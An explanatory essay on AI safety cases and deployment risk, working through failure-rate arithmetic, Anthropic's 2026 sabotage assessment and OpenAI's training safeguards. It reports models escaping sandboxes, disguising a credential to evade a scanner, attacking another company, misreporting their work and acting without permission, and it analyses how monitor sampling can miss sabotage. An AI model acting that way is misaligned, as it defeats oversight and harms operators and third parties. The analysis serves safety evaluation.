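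## Deciding whether to deploy a model that cannot be fully predicted

A company that deploys a model despite limited confidence in it should at least be able to explain why. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

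A safety case can fall short of proof. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, asks for a clear argument that other people can check, ideally one that ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned against expecting high confidence from the sketches researchers wrote in 2024.

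### Inability, propensity and containment

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, that it doesn't tend to cause it, or that its surroundings would prevent or limit the damage. Each claim needs a different kind of prediction.

| Claim | What someone has to predict | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | That no permitted context brings out the ability (a worst-case guarantee) | Experts' best attempts to make the model succeed |
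| Propensity | How often the model does harm over the contexts of use (a rate forecast), and where the exceptions lie (a characterisation) | Simulated scenarios, replayed conversations, pilot use |
| Containment by a fixed limit | That the surrounding software never lets the action through (a worst-case guarantee about the software) | Inspection of the code, attempts to break out |
| Containment by a monitor | Whether each output is harmful, as it appears (single-case prediction) | Trials with known harmful outputs |

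The easiest safety claim to defend for a weak model is that it can't do something harmful, because nobody then has to know how often it would try. But this claim stops holding as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level AI researcher. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could enable the model to do the job within three months. It called this argument more tenuous than the one for any earlier model, and expected that models would probably be able to replace such a researcher soon.

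A developer can rely on a somewhat inaccurate estimate of how a model tends to behave when each failure would be minor. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the acceptable failure rate is so low that the developer needs something close to a worst-case guarantee. A fixed limit on tool calls can provide one, but only for actions that someone anticipated and blocked.

Developers usually combine the claims. Suppose that a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 100,000, and that a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If these failures are independent, an attempt goes undetected in one task in ten million. They may not be independent, because an attempt unusual enough to be missed in testing may also be unusual enough for the monitor to miss.

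### One model in three jobs

Suppose a model called Clerk fails on one task in 100,000, whatever the task. A company considers it for three jobs: translating product descriptions, answering customers and paying refunds, and working as an agent with wide access to the company's computers.

| Job | Tasks a year | Expected failures a year | Largest loss from one failure | Failures × largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
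| Translation | 10 million | 100 | €20 | €2,000 |
| Customer service with refunds | 2 million | 20 | €500 | €10,000 |
| Agent with wide access | 10,000 | 0.1 | €1 billion | €100 million |

The agent fails least often, about once in ten years, but it carries by far the most risk. The last column gives an upper limit on the average yearly loss, since most failures would cause less than the maximum loss. The true average for the agent may be thousands of times lower, but the company can't tell without knowing how severe its rare failures would be.

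The company can start from the loss it is willing to accept and calculate the failure rate it can allow. To keep the last column at €10,000 or less, it could allow one failure in 20,000 translations, one in 100,000 customer conversations, or one in a billion agent tasks. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 60,000, 300,000 and three billion tests, respectively, without a failure to demonstrate these rates. Three billion tests is 300,000 times the number of tasks the agent performs in a year.

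Restricting the agent is much cheaper than testing it that thoroughly. If backups and narrower permissions reduce the largest loss to €1 million, the company needs three million clean tests. If they reduce it to €10,000, the company needs only 30,000 tests.

An average is also the wrong measure when one loss could end the business. The company can budget for €10,000 of mistaken refunds every year, but a loss of €1 billion might bankrupt it before good years could offset it.

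The largest possible loss can be hard to work out even for a simple job. A €500 limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If a particular phrase triggers Clerk's failures, as one does Password's, and a customer posts it online, 10,000 people could claim €500 each and cost the company €5 million. A daily limit on total refunds would prevent this even if nobody had found the phrase beforehand. Translation is also no longer harmless if someone uses Clerk to translate the dosage leaflet for a medicine.

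### Is safety a property of the model?

Clerk has the same failure rate in every job, yet the figures in the last column differ by a factor of up to 50,000. This supports the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that few questions about AI safety can be answered by looking at the model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse. A phishing email, which tricks people into visiting a malicious website, may read exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model never sees the website. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. Because someone can always misuse a model, they would use red teams to give early warning of what attackers can do with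 new models. They allow a few exceptions, such as copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

The argument is weaker for an agent that does harm without a malicious user. The model that writes a phishing email lacks a crucial fact, but an agent that deletes a company's records may have every relevant fact in its context. Its failure rate then matters a great deal and depends on the model. In the obedience experiment, models behaved very differently in the same setting.

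A model's abilities also affect how well containment limits the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to an internal chat channel. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), found one, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up, so an operator could have calculated the largest loss they could cause from the list of permissions. The same calculation would have been too low for this model.

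A developer also can't foresee every setting in which a model will be used. A model sold to the general public ends up in thousands of products, and some of their operators won't set spending limits or monitor logs. The only protection present in all of them is the model's own tendency to behave well. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. This modest position fits Clerk's arithmetic better, because the model influences both how often failures occur and how much harm they can do.

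### Anthropic's case against sabotage

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is an example of a developer combining these claims. In one section, Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage an organisation that uses it, by tampering with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible".

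The argument starts with what to expect before testing the model. Its similar predecessor, Opus 4.5, had shown no sign of consistently pursuing a harmful goal, which was one reason for optimism. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create misaligned models, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a consistent or well-hidden goal. They also had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it encouraged power-seeking. No score exceeded 18, though a model's rating of its successor's training is weak evidence.

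Anthropic points out that this reasoning can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It works only when a new model resembles an older one with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for relying on a record of past products.

The next step, the alignment assessment, combined simulated scenarios, pilot use, outside testing and several person-weeks of work on the model's internals. The model sometimes took risky shortcuts, such as sending unauthorised emails to finish a task, but the researchers found no sign of a dangerous goal behind them. Anthropic thinks the work on internals would probably have revealed a goal that was active in many contexts, but not one confined to contexts the researchers hadn't studied.

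A model with a harmful goal might hide it during the assessment. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is too unreliable to do this consistently, since it makes mistakes with dates and accidentally deletes files. Researchers asked it to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main work, and it succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored. If attempts are independent, it would succeed five times in a row only about once in 5,000 tries. This is good evidence against a plan that requires many hidden actions, but a single well-placed act would still succeed almost one time in five.

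Anthropic also tested its methods on models in which researchers had planted flaws. A fully automated audit found seven of ten unusual behaviours. In another exercise, a researcher working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. All these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

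The last part of the case is containment. Anthropic restricts access to sensitive resources, has people review code, and runs an automatic monitor on at least 10% of the prompts that most employees send to its coding agent. If a plan needed 50 separate suspicious prompts and the monitor flagged every one it checked, a 10% sample would miss all of them only about once in 200 times, but it would miss a single suspicious prompt 90% of the time. Anthropic had not tested its monitors end to end, and it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers.

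Anthropic examined eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It rated the model's lack of propensity for sabotage as a moderate or strong protection on every route, and monitoring as a weak or moderate one. Its safety case therefore depends most on predicting how the model will behave, including in untested contexts.

A more capable model would also weaken several parts of the case at once, because it would probably be better at hiding a goal, planning over long periods and avoiding monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the arguments rely heavily on its understanding of the model's limits, and that a substantial change in any part of the case could substantially raise the risk.

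The conclusion is hard to use because it has no number attached. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million, and neither could compare it with a limit such as Price's one in ten million. Years without a catastrophe wouldn't show which reader was right. Anthropic adds that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, because releasing models keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but Anthropic is making this judgement itself and profits from releasing the models.

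### Safety cases before training

Anthropic was assessing a finished model, but a model can do damage long before its release. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer reinforces whatever scores well, so the model may already be running commands and using tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of this training.

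OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. None of these depends on the model being unable to do harm, which is appropriate because OpenAI had reported in August that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures developers should take, such as repairing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, attacking their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keeping records that nobody can alter.

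The decision rules are more unusual. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the proposal, describes a "dissent report", in which another person looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

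A dissent report makes sense because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, a flaw in the argument can matter far more than the risk calculated from it. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and may share its assumptions and its interest in finishing the run. The proposal also gives auditors enough access to check a case, which would help more if the auditors came from outside OpenAI.

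OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI researchers have adapted the method from safety-critical industries. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

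### What developers knew before the incidents of 2026

OpenAI probably had some warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A post it published on 20 July describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not revealed. In one case, it found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It restored access several weeks before publishing the post.

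The attack on Hugging Face followed a similar pattern, since METR found that the agents were apparently trying to learn how an evaluation scored them. The earlier failures therefore supported a partial description of the models' behaviour: a persistent model working on a scored task may target the system that holds the answers. That would have been a good reason to watch such tasks closely, but nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI expected hundreds of agents to join an attack on another company.

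OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. The attack doesn't contradict this, because the statement was about one model under new monitoring.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July attack, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and tested its security continuously. Containment still failed again on 20 September, when a model in training used a gap in the network settings to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had strong reasons to find the gap but missed it, just as testers miss failures they haven't thought of.

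Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. This is evidence against relying on containment alone, though Anthropic had not done so. It doesn't refute the February judgement, which was about sabotage leading to catastrophe.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra worked better, in that they led OpenAI to cancel the model's launch in September 2026. It had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

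Comparing a new model with the old one requires much less information than a full forecast. If the same tests and judge find more deception in the new model, the developer has reason to hold it back, even if neither rate is accurate for real use. A bad result is also easier to interpret than a good one, since a model may behave well only because it recognised the test.

OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it. If the new training targets the failures that these tests found, a better score on the same tests will be weaker evidence of safety, because the training may have removed only the failures they can detect. OpenAI would learn more from new tests not used in the training.

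### Release in stages

Developers who can't predict every failure can still try to find failures while they are small. Shevlane and colleagues recommend increasing a model's exposure gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates, and retesting it after updates that could increase the risk, such as access to new tools.

A pilot of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, but it has only about a 10% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000. Even if the pilot is clean, the failure rate could be as high as three per 10,000 tasks under the 3/n bound. A next stage of 100,000 tasks could therefore contain 30 failures, while a stage of 20,000 would contain about six at most. Smaller stages limit the damage but delay the benefits, and they don't help with contexts that arise only after the full release, such as attacks by people who had no access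 to the pilot.

The protections can change from stage to stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, prioritizes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release. This order makes sense because a model gets harder to contain as it becomes more useful, since the sandbox needs openings once employees give the model access to their code and messages.

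Monitoring limits the damage only if someone acts on it quickly enough. The system that Help Net Security describes uses classifiers to read the model's internal activity at every token, much as probes do, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. It adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI had a central control that could stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

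Suppose that Clerk starts paying ten wrongful refunds of €500 every minute. The company loses €300,000 if it takes an hour to stop the payments, but only about €2,900 if it takes 35 seconds. A stop control can greatly reduce this loss, but only after somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, and those two steps are likely to account for most of the delay.

The developer also has to be able to withdraw the model. It can switch the model off for everyone if the model runs only on its own computers, but it can't delete other people's copies once it has published the parameters.

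### When the first failure cannot be undone

Releasing a model in stages, monitoring it and withdrawing it all depend on having time to respond to the first failure. Anthropic explicitly assumes that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which would give people time to notice a harmful plan spreading between copies of a model. This is plausible for a plan that needs many copies to cooperate, but not for a single command that destroys the only copy of a hospital's records or opens a valve at a chemical plant.

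Information is especially hard to take back. When OpenAI's model posted its results publicly, OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, and a rival company's model picked it up too. The method was a harmless way to train small language models faster, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the method had been a recipe for a weapon.

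*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) partly accounts for such cases by including "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for deciding which risks to prepare for in advance. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a small, restricted deployment could pose an extreme risk if a model is capable and misaligned enough.

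Operators can often make an action reversible before they give a model access to it, for example by holding large payments for a day or keeping backups the model can't reach. They can also require a person to approve each deletion. But OpenAI found that each step its long-running model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so the person approving a step needs to see the steps that came before it.

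Some actions can't be made reversible, and for these a low failure rate in testing is not enough. Clerk would have needed three billion clean tests before working as an agent that could lose €1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost far more. The operator needs either good evidence that the model can't do the harm or a fixed limit that the model can't get around. Without either, the cautious choice is to withhold the access needed for such actions, even if the same model continues to translate and pay refunds.

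OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar test for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes their proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. If OpenAI is right about monitoring, plans that depend on stopping a model in time will become less reliable as the possible losses grow.
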